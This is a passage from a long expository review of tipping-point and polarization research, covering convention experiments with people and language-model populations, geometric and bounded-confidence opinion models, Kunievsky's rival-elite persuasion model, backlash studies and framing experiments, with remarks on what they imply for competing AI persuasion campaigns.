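Two experiments have looked for the tipping point directly, one with people and one with language models. Both studied arbitrary conventions rather than political beliefs. Neither set two committed minorities against each other, so they tested the one-sided threshold but not the cusp.

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), Centola, Becker and colleagues recruited 194 people online and placed them in ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, group members met in random pairs, and both partners typed a name for a face in a picture. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Every group soon agreed on one name. The experimenters then added confederates who always used a different one.

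In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25 percent, on average only 6 percent of the other participants were using the new name at the end. In the five groups with 25 percent or more, most of the participants adopted it. The largest minority that failed made up 21 percent of its group, and the smallest that succeeded made up 25 percent. One pair of groups differed by a single confederate, and the minority succeeded only in the group with the extra one.

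These results support a tipping point but not the naming game's figure of 10 percent. Centola and colleagues explain them with a different model, in which people choose whichever name would have earned them the most with the partners they remember. Participants behaved as if they remembered about 12 encounters, and people with longer memories are harder to tip. The team does not expect 25 percent to be a universal threshold. Its participants had no emotional attachment to the established name, and a few wrong guesses cost them very little, whereas people who change a political belief can lose friends.

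Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran a similar game with language models from 2023 and 2024. Two agents at a time chose between the letters Q and M, gaining 100 points for a match and losing 50 for a mismatch. Each agent's prompt included its last few rounds but no mention of a wider population. After the whole population settled on one letter, the researchers added agents that always chose the other.

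| Model | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 6 of 48 (13%) | 1 of 48 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10 of 24 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 of 24 (21%) | 5 of 24 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 16 of 24 (67%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

The thresholds vary so widely because most of these populations favour M. Individual agents showed no detectable preference on their first move, yet all 40 populations of Llama 3.1 agents settled on M when they started without a convention. The preference emerged as agents remembered more earlier rounds and reacted differently to the same history depending on which letter had succeeded.

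Critics suggested that such results could come from data leakage, in which models reproduce patterns from their training text. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers that the team set out to study how model populations behave in a standard experiment, and that the shared preference appeared even when individual agents began without one. Ashery and colleagues had also repeated the convention-forming part with random strings of characters, which the models were unlikely to have seen before, and populations still developed preferences.

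The naming game treats A and B as interchangeable, so equal numbers of committed agents have equal influence. In the Llama 3.1 population, however, committed supporters of Q had to make up 42 percent of the agents to overturn M, while M could replace Q without any committed agents. Two swarms of the same size, using the same model, could therefore have very unequal influence if the public finds one position easier to adopt. Asking individuals for their first reactions might not reveal which position that is.

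## Two duelling influencers and the test of whether people recoil

In the models so far, a message either attracts people or leaves them where they are. *A Geometric Model of Opinion Polarization* (Hązła, Jin and colleagues, 2019) analyzes how two competing influencers would affect a population that recoils from messages it dislikes. Most experiments suggest that real people rarely recoil.

### A model in which people recoil

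Each person in the model holds opinions on several topics. With two topics, say a new motorway and more city parks, the opinions are a pair of numbers such as (0.6, 0.8), where a positive number means support and a negative one means opposition. The squares of the numbers always add up to 1, so a person who starts to feel more strongly about the motorway must feel less strongly about parks. Hązła and colleagues think of this as a fixed budget of importance.

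A campaign message v is a pair of the same kind. To find out how far a person's opinions u agree with it, multiply the two pairs topic by topic and add the results. This number, written u·v, runs from 1 (identical) through 0 (unrelated) to −1 (exactly opposite). On hearing the message, the person moves to:

u + η(u·v)v, rescaled so that the squares add up to 1 again

The number η sets the strength of the message. A positive u·v draws the person toward the message, and a negative one pushes them away.

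Suppose η is 1 and the message only supports the motorway, so v = (1, 0). Anna holds (0.6, 0.8) and Ben holds (−0.6, 0.8), so they disagree about the motorway and both want parks. Anna moves to (1.2, 0.8), which rescales to (0.83, 0.55). Ben recoils to (−1.2, 0.8), which rescales to (−0.83, 0.55). Their agreement falls from 0.28 to −0.38. Both still want parks, but parks now matter less to each of them. A second identical message lowers their agreement to −0.80, and a third to −0.95.

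A message against the motorway, (−1, 0), has the same effect, because the two minus signs in (u·v)v cancel. Ben now likes the message and Anna recoils from it. Exactly opposite campaigns therefore add up instead of cancelling. One message from each side takes Anna and Ben to −0.80, as two messages from the same side would. Their average opinion on the motorway stays at 0 throughout, while the variance rises from 0.36 to 0.90.

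The average stays the same only because the two sides start out equal. With seven people like Anna and three like Ben, one message from each side raises the average from 0.24 to 0.38. Equal campaigns therefore increase a majority's lead here, whereas they would reduce it in the voter model.

Neither campaign can win over an opponent by arguing directly for its own position. Hązła and colleagues accept this consequence and suggest that real persuasion mostly works by linking a new claim to something the listener already believes. In the example, a message of (0.6, 0.8) supports the motorway but puts more weight on parks, so Ben agrees with it slightly. After hearing it three times, he holds (0.24, 0.97) and mildly supports the motorway. Anna has not moved because she already held the message's position, and her agreement with Ben has risen to 0.92.

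An influencer may have little reason to look for such common ground. Hązła and colleagues consider two people who have no opinion yet on a new product and whose agreement on other topics is −0.5. One message that wins as much support as possible from both raises their agreement to −0.13. A message that wins as much as possible from only one of them lowers it to −0.63. If only strong supporters buy the product or turn out to vote, the second message can work better for the influencer, with the extra division as a side effect.

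Messages with no aim would also divide people. Hązła and colleagues proved that if each message points in a random direction, any two people eventually either agree completely or hold exactly opposite views. The angle between their opinions stays the same on average, so their chance of ending up as opposites is the starting angle divided by 180 degrees. Anna and Ben start 74 degrees apart, which gives them a 41 percent chance.

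### Two influencers taking turns

Real opponents rarely send exact opposites of each other's messages. In the model, each of the two influencers has a fixed message, v or v′, and a randomly chosen one speaks at each step. The first theorem covers messages that agree to some extent (v·v′ > 0). In that case, almost everyone's opinions end up either between v and v′ or between their opposites, −v and −v′.

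When the campaigns are opposed, v·v′ is negative. Since v′ and −v′ have the same effect, the theorem still applies with v′ replaced by −v′. One camp ends up between v and −v′, and the other between −v and v′, so each camp supports one campaign and rejects the other.

Suppose the first influencer promotes only the motorway, with (1, 0), and the second opposes it and promotes parks, with (−0.8, 0.6). One camp ends up between (1, 0) and (0.8, −0.6), in favour of the motorway and indifferent or hostile to parks. The other ends up between (−1, 0) and (−0.8, 0.6). The campaigns have linked two topics that people used to judge separately, which political scientists call issue alignment. As a result, nobody still favours both the motorway and parks, as Anna originally did.

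Under the first theorem, people in the same camp may still differ. A second theorem gives a condition under which they don't:

v·v′ > 1/√(2 + η)

If the condition holds, any two people end up either in full agreement or exactly opposed, although both poles keep shifting as the influencers take turns. With η = 1, the threshold is 0.58. For opposed campaigns, the equivalent condition is that v·v′ is below −0.58, which the motorway campaigns meet at −0.8. The condition is sufficient but may not be necessary, since the same thing happened in simulations whenever v·v′ was not zero.

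"Polarization" in these theorems also includes the case where everyone ends up in the same camp, which happens if they start close enough together. Two camps of similar size are very likely when the population is large and each combination of views is as common at the start as its opposite.

The exception is a pair of campaigns on unrelated topics, such as (1, 0) for the motorway and (0, 1) for parks. Gaitonde, Kleinberg and Tardos (2021), in *Polarization in Geometric Opinion Dynamics*, showed that such a population polarizes only in a weaker sense. Every message multiplies a person's opinion on its topic by 1 + η before rescaling, so only the difference between the two message counts matters. When η is 1, Anna and Ben's agreement is −0.95 if the motorway is three messages ahead, 0.98 if parks are three messages ahead, and 0.28 again once the counts are level.

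If chance picks the topic each time, the gap between the counts tends to grow. Later on, one topic is usually far ahead, and everyone is either strongly for it or strongly against it. But the counts also become equal again infinitely often, and each time the original mixture of views returns. If one topic gets more messages on average, it eventually takes a permanent lead and the strong form of polarization returns. In this model, a campaign with a larger budget can decide which topic the public thinks about, but the public splits only if people disagree about that topic.

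### People who ignore distant opinions

Opposed campaigns can also divide people who never recoil but ignore opinions far from their own (bounded confidence). Nasim and Fay compared their language models with a population of this kind.

Deffuant, Amblard and colleagues (2002), in *How can extremism prevail?*, added extremists on both sides to a version in which people also differ in certainty. Each person has an opinion x between −1 and +1 and an uncertainty U, and takes seriously the range from x − U to x + U. When two people meet, the overlap h between their ranges determines how much each one influences the other. If h is larger than the speaker's uncertainty, the listener moves toward the speaker by:

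μ × (h / speaker's uncertainty − 1) × (speaker's opinion − listener's opinion)

The constant μ sets the speed. The listener's uncertainty moves toward the speaker's in the same way.

For example, an extremist at +1 with an uncertainty of 0.1 meets a moderate at 0.2 with an uncertainty of 1.2. Their ranges overlap by 0.2, which is twice the extremist's uncertainty. With μ = 0.5, the moderate moves halfway, to 0.6, and its uncertainty falls to 0.65. The extremist doesn't move, because the overlap is much smaller than the moderate's uncertainty. Their low uncertainty makes extremists act almost like committed agents, although the model doesn't require them to.

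Deffuant and colleagues found three kinds of outcome when both sides had equal numbers of extremists. The table illustrates them with runs of 200 agents.

| Moderates' initial uncertainty | Extremists in the population | What happened to the moderates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 20% | 96% stayed moderate |
| 1.2 | 25% | 43% went to one extreme and 56% to the other |
| 1.4 | 10% | 98% went to the same extreme |
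| 1.4 (another run) | 10% | All but one stayed near the centre |

In the first case, most moderates never come within reach of an extremist. In the second, they are within reach of both sides, and the extremists pull them apart. The last two runs had identical settings. Moderates first gathered near the middle and became more certain, and small random differences then determined whether they stayed in contact with one extreme and drifted toward it or lost contact with both. So two evenly matched groups of extremists can cancel out in one run, while in the next the whole population moves to one side. The third outcome is the least reliable. Independent reimplementations of the model also produced it, but it was uncommon and occurred more often with many extremists than with few.

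The results also depend on the exact rule. In the simplest version, where uncertainty never changes, the moderates split between the two extremes only if their uncertainty is around 0.4 or 0.5. Around 1, a single extreme can win. Above 1.2, the moderates always stay in the centre because they keep listening to both sides, so greater openness makes people more vulnerable to extremists only up to a point, after which it protects them.

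In *Opinion dynamics under the influence of radical groups, charismatic leaders, and other constant signals* (2015), Hegselmann and Krause studied sources that never change their opinion, and found that a stronger source can attract fewer followers. In a small example, one person starts at 0.6 and another at 0.2, and both repeatedly move to the average of all opinions within 0.45 of their own. A single radical fixed at 1 draws the first person up slowly enough to bring the second along, and both end at 1. Eight radicals pull the first person to 0.88 in one step, out of the second person's range, and the second person stays at 0.4. A swarm that floods a conversation could similarly lose people it would otherwise have reached through others.

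### Discounting and mutual reinforcement

Dandekar, Goel and Lee (2012), in *Biased Assimilation, Homophily and the Dynamics of Polarization*, modelled a milder form of biased assimilation, in which people discount unwelcome messages without recoiling from them. A person's opinion x runs from 0 to 1, and s is the share of support for the position at 1 in everything the person hears. If people give their own opinion a weight of 1, the rule is:

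new x = (x + xᵇs) / (1 + xᵇs + (1 − x)ᵇ(1 − s))

The exponent b measures bias. At b = 0, people average their own opinion with what they hear. At higher values, they give more weight to messages that agree with their own opinion.

Suppose two equal campaigns reach everyone, so s is 0.5. If b is 2, a person who starts at 0.6 moves to 0.62 and eventually reaches 1, while a person who starts at 0.4 ends at 0. If b is 0.5, the person at 0.6 moves to 0.58, and everyone eventually settles at 0.5. Equal campaigns polarize people on either side of the middle when b is above 1 and bring them together when it is below 1.

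Unequal campaigns shift the dividing line. If 60 percent of what people hear supports the position at 1 and b is 2, everyone who starts above 0.4 goes to 1, including people who were mildly opposed. Those below 0.4 still go to 0. With b at 0.5, everyone settles at 0.69. The stronger campaign gains support in both cases, but people converge on one opinion only if bias is weak.

Dandekar and colleagues also proved that when people average opinions, contact with like-minded people cannot by itself increase disagreement between neighbours. In their model, polarization also requires bias.

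*The influence of persuasion in opinion formation and polarization* (La Rocca, Braunstein and Vazquez, 2014) describes another way two camps can form. Its agents hold whole-number opinions from −M to +M, excluding 0. When two agents on the same side meet, they give each other new arguments, and with probability p both become one step more extreme. When agents from opposite sides meet, both become one step more moderate with probability q. If they were at −1 and +1, this puts them on the same side, chosen at random.

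Everything depends on the ratio r = p/q. While the two sides remain equal in size, each step outward from the centre is r times as common as the one before it. With five steps per side, this gives:

| Ratio r | Share at the two extremes | Share at the two most moderate positions | Variance (opinions rescaled to run from −1 to +1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67% | 1% | 0.84 |
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 0.44 |
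| 1/3 | 1% | 67% | 0.11 |

The average is zero in all three rows. None of these states is permanent, because a small imbalance eventually grows until everyone holds the same extreme opinion. But when r is large, the two camps last for a time proportional to r^M, so they can last longer than any realistic campaign.

The model has no outside campaigns, but it suggests that a swarm whose agents talk to their own side's supporters would work like a higher p, while one whose agents broker compromises across the divide would work like a higher q. If two swarms of the first kind competed, the public would polarize without anybody recoiling from the other side.

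### A month of messages from the other side

The best-known evidence for recoil is a Twitter experiment that Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018) describe in *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*. In October 2017, they surveyed 901 Democrats and 751 Republicans who used Twitter at least three times a week. A week later, they offered a random subset $11 to follow a bot for a month, without saying what it would post.

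The bot reposted 24 messages a day from politicians, commentators, media organisations and campaign groups on the other side, so Democrats saw conservative messages and Republicans saw liberal ones. Participants could earn more by answering weekly questions about the posts, which let the researchers check who had been paying attention. At the start and the end, everyone answered ten questions about social and economic policy, which the researchers combined into a scale from liberal to conservative.

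Republicans who followed the liberal bot became more conservative, by an estimated 0.11 to 0.59 standard deviations. The estimate was largest for those who followed the bot most attentively. Democrats who followed the conservative bot became slightly more liberal, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance.

Hązła and colleagues cite this experiment to defend their assumption that v and −v have the same effect. It supports the assumption only in part, because the model predicts recoil on both sides and the experiment detected it on only one. The participants were also partisans and regular Twitter users, and they saw a stream of posts from prominent opponents. They may have been reacting to those people as much as to their arguments.

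The older evidence has a different weakness. In *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (1979), Lord, Ross and Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't. Both groups reported that their views had become stronger. Dandekar and colleagues built their model to reproduce this finding. But the participants were describing how they thought their opinions had changed, and comparing their opinions before and after might have shown something different.

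### The search for backlash

Later researchers looked for recoil, which they usually call backlash or a backfire effect, in much larger samples. Wood and Porter (2019), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, ran five experiments with more than 10,100 people. They showed participants corrections of politicians' misleading claims on 52 issues, many chosen because backfire seemed likely. None of the corrections made people believe the false claim more firmly. But these experiments measured beliefs about facts, and people can accept a correction without changing their opinion of a policy or a politician.

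Guess and Coppock (2018) also tested opinions, in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* They ran three survey experiments on gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty, the last modelled on the 1979 study. They randomly assigned the evidence people saw, so they could compare them with similar people who had seen something else. They found no backlash, even under conditions that should favour it, according to theories of backlash.

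Coppock's book *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022) reports that, across a large collection of survey experiments, people on both sides of an issue moved toward the information they received by similar small amounts. If supporters of a policy moved a few points toward an argument, opponents usually did too, so the gap between them stayed about the same. People often rated unwelcome evidence as weak but moved toward it anyway, which may explain why they seem much more stubborn than they are.

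Survey experiments usually involve brief exposure to a single argument, while Bail and colleagues' participants saw hundreds of posts. Field experiments with longer exposure are therefore a better comparison, and three of them found little recoil:

- Levy (2021), in *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*, offered Facebook users subscriptions to liberal or conservative news outlets. News from the other side made people less hostile to the opposing party but had no detectable effect on their political opinions.
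- Broockman and Kalla (2022), in *The Manifold Effects of Partisan Media on Viewers' Beliefs and Attitudes*, paid regular viewers of Fox News, a conservative channel, to watch its rival CNN for a month. The viewers learned facts that Fox had covered less, and some of their attitudes became more moderate.
- Casas, Menchen-Trevino and Wojcieszak (2022), in *Exposure to Extremely Partisan News from the Other Political Side Shows Scarce Boomerang Effects*, paid liberals to read far-right websites and conservatives to read far-left ones. They chose material that ought to provoke recoil if anything does, and found little of it.

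The Fox News study is the closest counterpart to the Twitter study. It also gave conservatives a month of material from the other side, but it had the opposite effect. One possible reason is that news programmes contain a lot of information, while posts by politicians and activists are often attacks. Recoil may therefore occur only with certain audiences and certain kinds of message. That would still matter for AI swarms, because an operator who wanted to provoke people could test thousands of messages to find the ones that cause recoil.

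### How much of the polarization result depends on recoil

In the geometric model, even weak recoil can divide a population. *Inevitability of Polarization in Geometric Opinion Exchange* (Alidou, Baligács and colleagues, 2024) removes the influencers and lets people influence one another. In one set of simulations, 100 people held opinions on four topics, and attraction was nine times as strong as recoil. Over 1,000 runs, the population still typically split into two opposite camps of roughly equal size.

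Their proofs assume some recoil. *Geometric opinion exchange polarizes in every dimension* (Alidou, Baligács and Hązła, 2025) extends the main result to any number of topics when attraction and recoil are equally strong. The only exceptions are populations that start out divided into groups whose opinions are completely unrelated. No one has yet proved how large the two camps become when attraction and recoil differ in strength.

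The table shows what changes for Anna and Ben if there is no recoil. They start with an agreement of 0.28 and an average opinion of 0 on the motorway, then hear one message in favour of it, followed by one against. In the first two rows, the geometric rule applies to messages they like. In the last row, each message pulls both of them with the same strength of 0.2, whatever they think of it.

| Response to a disliked message | Average after the first message | Agreement after the first message | Average after both | Agreement after both |
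|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recoil from it | 0 | −0.38 | 0 | −0.80 |
| Ignore it | 0.12 | −0.06 | 0 | −0.38 |
| Move toward it | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.32 |

The opposed campaigns cancel out in the average under all three rules. If Anna and Ben each ignore the other side, enough messages still drive them to opposite poles, but half as fast as with recoil, because each message moves one person instead of two. Exactly opposed campaigns therefore polarize people even without recoil, provided that people ignore messages they dislike. They don't polarize people who respond to both sides about equally, as Coppock found people do.

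A population could still polarize even if people move toward unwelcome messages, because they may move less than the other side's supporters do. In Dandekar and colleagues' model with b = 2, a message entirely in favour of a position moves a mild supporter from 0.6 to 0.71 and a mild opponent from 0.4 to 0.48. Both move toward the message, and their shifts differ by only about two points on a 100-point scale. Yet under equal campaigns, the same rule eventually moves the supporter to 1 and the opponent to 0. A survey experiment would need a large sample to detect such a small difference, but competing swarms could repeat their messages often enough for it to matter.

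## Two rival elites for whom persuasion becomes cheap

The committed agents and influencers in the models so far push toward a fixed position regardless of cost. In Kunievsky's model, an elite, meaning whoever governs, decides how far to move public opinion and pays to move it, but may want the opposite policy next year. The model shows which state of opinion such an elite would choose, and how that choice changes when AI makes persuasion cheaper.

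### What the elite wants and what it pays

There are two policies, 0 and 1, and p is the share of the public that supports policy 1. The elite can carry out only the policy that the majority supports. If p is ½, the elite can choose either.

In each period, the elite prefers policy 1 with probability π and policy 0 otherwise. It might favour free trade one year and tariffs the next because the economy has changed. It earns a prize H whenever the policy matches its current preference.

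The cost of moving opinion is convex, so each further point costs more than the one before. In the numerical work, a shift of size x costs k·x², so a shift twice as large costs four times as much. Better persuasion technology lowers k. After a shift, opinion stays where the elite left it until someone pays to move it again.

Polarization, on Kunievsky's index, is highest when p is ½.

### Why a single elite prefers a divided public

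With only two periods, the easiest way to find the elite's best choice is to start from the last one. If the majority already supports the preferred policy, the elite does nothing and collects the prize. Otherwise its cheapest remedy is to move p to exactly ½, since support beyond that costs more and changes nothing. This is worthwhile if p is no further from ½ than:

Δ = √(H/k)

With a prize of 0.04 and k = 4, Δ is 0.1, so the elite will persuade enough people to get a majority if p is between 0.4 and 0.6. If k falls to 1, Δ doubles to 0.2 and the range widens to 0.3–0.7.

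Now take the first period, with k = 1 and 35 percent of the public in favour of policy 1. The elite currently wants policy 0 and has its majority, so it could save its money. But it may want policy 1 next time, and it would then have to pay to move p all the way from 0.35 to ½. Spending something now reduces that later bill. If the elite values both periods equally, it picks the new share p₁ that minimizes:

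k(p₁ − 0.35)² + π·k(½ − p₁)²

The first term is today's cost and the second is the expected cost of completing the move later. Because the cost is convex, two small moves cost less than one large one. With π = ½, the best choice is 0.40, a third of the way to an even split, which lowers the total expected cost from 0.011 to 0.0075.

Moving support away from ½ would cost the elite money today and increase what it has to spend later. Moving support past ½ would either lose the policy the elite wants now or buy support it doesn't need. The elite therefore only moves support toward an even split. Kunievsky calls this the polarization pull.

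In this example, a lower k makes the elite willing to intervene when opinion is more lopsided, but it does not change how far the elite moves opinion when it prepares for a change of mind. With k = 4, the elite intervenes in the first period only if support for policy 1 is between 38 and 62 percent. With k = 1, the lower limit falls to 26 percent. Both ranges are wider than in the last period because moving opinion in the first period also helps the elite later.

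Kunievsky proves that the pull toward ½ persists with an unlimited number of periods. The elite either moves opinion toward ½ or leaves it alone. When persuasion gets cheaper, the elite's next move toward ½ is often larger and never smaller. In the numerical solutions, the pull is also stronger when the elite is more patient or the prize is larger.

The pull comes from the elite's uncertainty about its own future preferences. If the chance of wanting policy 1 next time is 10 percent instead of 50, the elite in the example moves p from 0.35 to only 0.364. If the chance is zero, it doesn't move opinion.

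### A rival who governs next

In the second version of the model, elites A and B take turns in power and always want opposite policies. Chance still determines which policy each wants in a given period. Both face the same costs.

A now does poorly if it leaves opinion evenly split. If p is within Δ of ½ when B takes over, B either already has the majority it wants or finds it worthwhile to create one, so A gets nothing from that period. If p is further from ½, changing the majority would cost B more than it would gain. B then leaves opinion alone, and A still benefits if it happens to prefer the policy that the majority supports. Kunievsky calls the safe positions nearest to ½, which are ½ − Δ and ½ + Δ, "semi-locks".

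With two periods, A has four options worth considering: leave opinion where it is, move it to ½, or move it to either of the two semi-locks. The table applies the paper's equations to the earlier example, in which 35 percent support policy 1, the elite in power wants policy 0, and the elite in power next period is equally likely to want either policy.

| Cost k | Shares that B could overturn | A single elite moves p to | A, with B governing next, moves p to | p after B's turn |
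|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.35 (no change) | 0.35 (no change) | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.30 to 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.1 | All | 0.40 | 0.35 (no change) | 0.35 or 0.50 |

Opinion is already out of B's reach when k is 4 but within reach when k is 1, so in the second case A pays 0.0025 to push support down to 0.30. In return, A gets an even chance of a prize of 0.04 in a period when B governs. A single elite with the same costs would have moved opinion the other way.

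The last safe position disappears when k falls below four times the prize, or 0.16 in this example. When k is 0.1, it is worthwhile for B to overturn even a unanimous public. A therefore can't move opinion anywhere safe, and B moves it to an even split whenever B wants policy 1. In this example, cheaper persuasion first lowers polarization and then raises it.

The result also depends on where opinion starts. If support for policy 1 starts at 45 percent and k is 4, A will pay 0.01 to reach the semi-lock at 40 percent. If k is 1, the semi-lock is at 30 percent and costs 0.0225 to reach, which is more than the 0.02 A can expect to gain. A therefore leaves opinion at 45 percent, closer to an even split than when persuasion was expensive.

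For longer contests, Kunievsky solves the game numerically over 600 periods, assuming that each elite considers only current opinion and its current preference. When persuasion is expensive, neither elite intervenes in large regions, and a cohesive public stays cohesive. As persuasion becomes cheaper, the pull toward an even split grows, and when the cost is low, opinion converges on that split. A larger prize has a similar effect. With quadratic costs, only the ratio of the cost k to the prize H matters, so doubling the prize is equivalent to halving the cost.

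When persuasion is costly and both preferences are equally likely, an elite tends to enlarge a majority that already agrees with it and shrink one that doesn't. If one preference is much more likely, elites push harder for cohesion when that preference holds and for division in the rare periods when it doesn't. These solutions for chosen parameter values show that rivalry can lead to either cohesion or division, but they don't show how costly persuasion is for real elites.

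### What an even split leaves out

The index ignores how strongly people feel, so an evenly split public counts as maximally polarized even if it is lukewarm. The theorem therefore predicts only narrow majorities. The elites never try to make anyone angrier or more extreme, and the model could not represent such changes.

Leaving out how strongly people hold their opinions also weakens the model's explanation of why an elite would want a divided public. Near an even split, an elite can change the policy by persuading a few people, and the model assumes that those people are as easy to persuade as anyone else. If the public has separated into two camps that no longer listen to each other, those few people might be the hardest to persuade. An elite that wants to be able to change the policy later would then prefer a public with weak opinions to a bitterly divided one, even if both were split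 50–50.

An unofficial online simulator based on Kunievsky's paper describes semi-locks as regions of highly committed supporters who form entrenched tribes. In the paper, however, a semi-lock is only a margin of support. It protects a policy because overturning a large majority is expensive, even if its members hold their views weakly. No one seems to have published a reply to the paper or a formal extension of it yet.

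*AI and Social Media*, a paper on the political economy of online platforms, describes how polarization can arise without any elite wanting it. Platforms use AI to recommend whatever keeps people engaged, which makes people less likely to see opposing views. Voters move apart, and the parties follow them. In Kunievsky's model, elites influence voters rather than the reverse.

### Rivals with fixed goals who campaign at once

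A persuasion swarm pursues one goal, whereas the elites in this model keep changing theirs. If a single elite's preference never changes, the pull toward polarization mostly disappears. If the elite lacks a majority and has the means to win one, it persuades just enough people to do so and then stops.

The incentive to lock in a majority grows stronger. With k = 4 and 55 percent in favour of policy 1, an elite that always wants policy 1 would pay 0.01 to raise support to 60 percent, which guarantees that the policy stays in place during its rival's turn. If persuasion were so cheap that no majority was safe, the rival would bring opinion back to an even split, where whoever governs picks the policy.

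Taking turns is a stronger assumption. Kunievsky justifies it by arguing that a ruling elite has much more influence over opinion than the opposition does. This argument fits state broadcasters and schools better than two swarms posting in the same week.

Economists often model simultaneous contests by giving each side a chance of winning equal to its share of the total effort. If each unit of effort costs c, two equal rivals competing for a prize worth H each choose an effort of H/(4c) and so spend a quarter of the prize. If c halves, each spends the same amount as before but sends twice as many messages. The extra messages cancel out in the odds, which stay even. Their effect on the spread of opinion depends on how people respond to them, which neither kind of model describes.

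### Persuasion that fades and audiences that run out

A semi-lock is worth creating only if opinion stays there until the rival's turn. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) contacted people again five to ten months after they had talked with an AI persuader about a policy. The average effect on their agreement with the policy had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 percentage points. If A's shift from 0.35 to 0.30 faded in the same proportion, p would drift back to about 0.34, well within B's reach. A could hold p at 0.30 by continuing to campaign, but it would then have to keep spending money instead of spending it once. Fading also gives a single elite less reason to prepare opinion in advance.

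The evidence supports the assumption that persuasion costs are convex, but it is less clear that AI has lowered them much. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) estimated that winning over a voter cost $48 to $74 with a chatbot, against $100 with video advertisements. The difficulty was getting people to talk to the chatbot. They estimated that advertising it on Meta's platforms to 130 million American adults would produce only about 57,000 votes. To move p from 0.35 to 0.40 in a public of that size, an elite would have to persuade 6.5 million people.

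The price comparison also depends heavily on how much of each method's effect is assumed to survive outside a survey experiment. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of an advertisement's effect would survive in the real world, and used the lowest answer, 1 percent. They assumed that all of a chatbot's effect would survive. With the experts' median answer of 14 percent, advertisements would cost about $7 per voter, far less than chatbots.

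Chatbots have improved since then. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in two survey experiments with 19,145 people that newer models outperformed standard campaign advertisements. That lowers the cost of persuading someone who is already talking to a chatbot. An elite still has to find enough people willing to talk to one, and the large shifts that would overturn a secure majority depend on that most of all.

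Persuasion may not become equally cheap for both rivals. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even when both sides can use the best AI, the companies that build it could tilt a contest by deciding which positions their models will argue for. Unequal costs could matter a great deal in Kunievsky's equations, because B's costs determine how large a majority A needs, while A's own costs determine what it pays for that majority. Suppose again that A wants policy 0 and that 45 percent support policy 1. If k is 1 for A and 4 for B, A can secure its majority for 0.0025. If the two values are swapped, A must pay 0.09, which is more than the prizes from both periods together.

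## Human campaigns that faced each other: framing experiments and election advertising

Political scientists have long studied voters who hear from rival campaigns. These campaigns use news, leaflets, television and doorstep conversations instead of AI agents, but the studies examine how people respond when they hear both sides, which the mathematical models have to assume.

### When leaders agree and when they divide

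The political scientist John Zaller, in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), argued that people rarely have a fixed opinion on each issue. They put one together when somebody asks, from whatever considerations come to mind. A consideration is any reason to lean one way or the other, such as "the war is costing too many lives". The process has three steps:

- **Receive:** People who follow politics closely hear and understand more political messages.
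- **Accept:** People resist messages that conflict with their values or party loyalty, but only if they know enough to notice the conflict. Inattentive people therefore accept messages that better-informed members of their own party would reject.
- **Sample:** When a pollster asks, people average the considerations they can easily recall, which tend to be recent ones.

In an invented example, everyone starts with ten considerations in favour of a policy and ten against. If both parties' leaders support the policy, they send a total of 50 messages in favour. If the parties divide, Party A's leaders send 50 messages in favour and Party B's send 50 against. Each attentive person receives 80 percent of all messages, and each inattentive person receives 20 percent. Everyone accepts the messages they receive from their own party, and accepts those from either party when the parties agree. When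 the parties divide, attentive people reject nine in ten of the messages they receive from the other party, and inattentive people reject one in five. The table shows the percentage of each group's considerations that end up favouring the policy.

| Messages | Attentive, party A | Attentive, party B | Inattentive, party A | Inattentive, party B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
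| Both parties in favour | 83 | 83 | 67 | 67 | 75 |
| A in favour, B against | 78 | 22 | 53 | 47 | 50 |
| A in favour, B silent | 83 | 58 | 67 | 64 | 68 |

When leaders agree, attentive people follow them most closely, whatever their party. When leaders are divided, their opposing campaigns leave average opinion where it would be with no messages, but they polarize the attentive members of the two parties, who end up 56 points apart.

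Zaller's best-known case is the Vietnam War. Zaller's article *Information, Values, and Opinion* also applied the model to the war, in a version with two opposing streams of messages. In 1964, leaders of both parties mostly backed American involvement, and among both liberals and conservatives, people who paid more attention to politics were more likely to support it. By 1970, many prominent politicians opposed the war. The most attentive liberals had turned against it, while the most attentive conservatives still supported it. Liberals and conservatives who paid little attention to politics differed much less.

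At first, in the mid-1960s, the case for the war was much more prominent than the case against it, which reached mainly the most attentive liberals. Liberals with a moderate interest in politics heard enough to pick up the government's case but too little to learn their own side's objections. A weaker campaign can therefore lose people who would have agreed with it if they had heard it.

These surveys can't show that leaders caused the split, since politicians also follow their voters. Berinsky (2007), in *Assuming the Costs of War*, questioned whether a split requires two campaigns. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Democratic leaders offered no clear and united opposition, yet attentive Democrats diverged sharply from attentive Republicans. Berinsky argued that these Democrats knew where President Bush stood and took the other side. If he is right, a campaign with a well-known partisan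 sponsor can polarize the public without an opposing campaign.

### Opposed frames

A frame is a way of presenting an issue that emphasizes one consideration over others. In *The Structure of Political Argument and the Logic of Issue Framing*, Sniderman and Theriault (2004) asked people whether they would let a hate group hold a political rally. When the question began by mentioning the importance of free speech, 85 percent said yes, compared with 45 percent when it began with the risk of violence.

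Other respondents heard both considerations, as voters usually do in a public debate. For them, the frames lost most of their power to move people away from their own values. Those who cared most about freedom tended to favour the rally, and those who cared most about order tended to oppose it. Sniderman and Theriault found the same pattern for government spending on the poor, where one frame stressed helping people get ahead and the other higher taxes.

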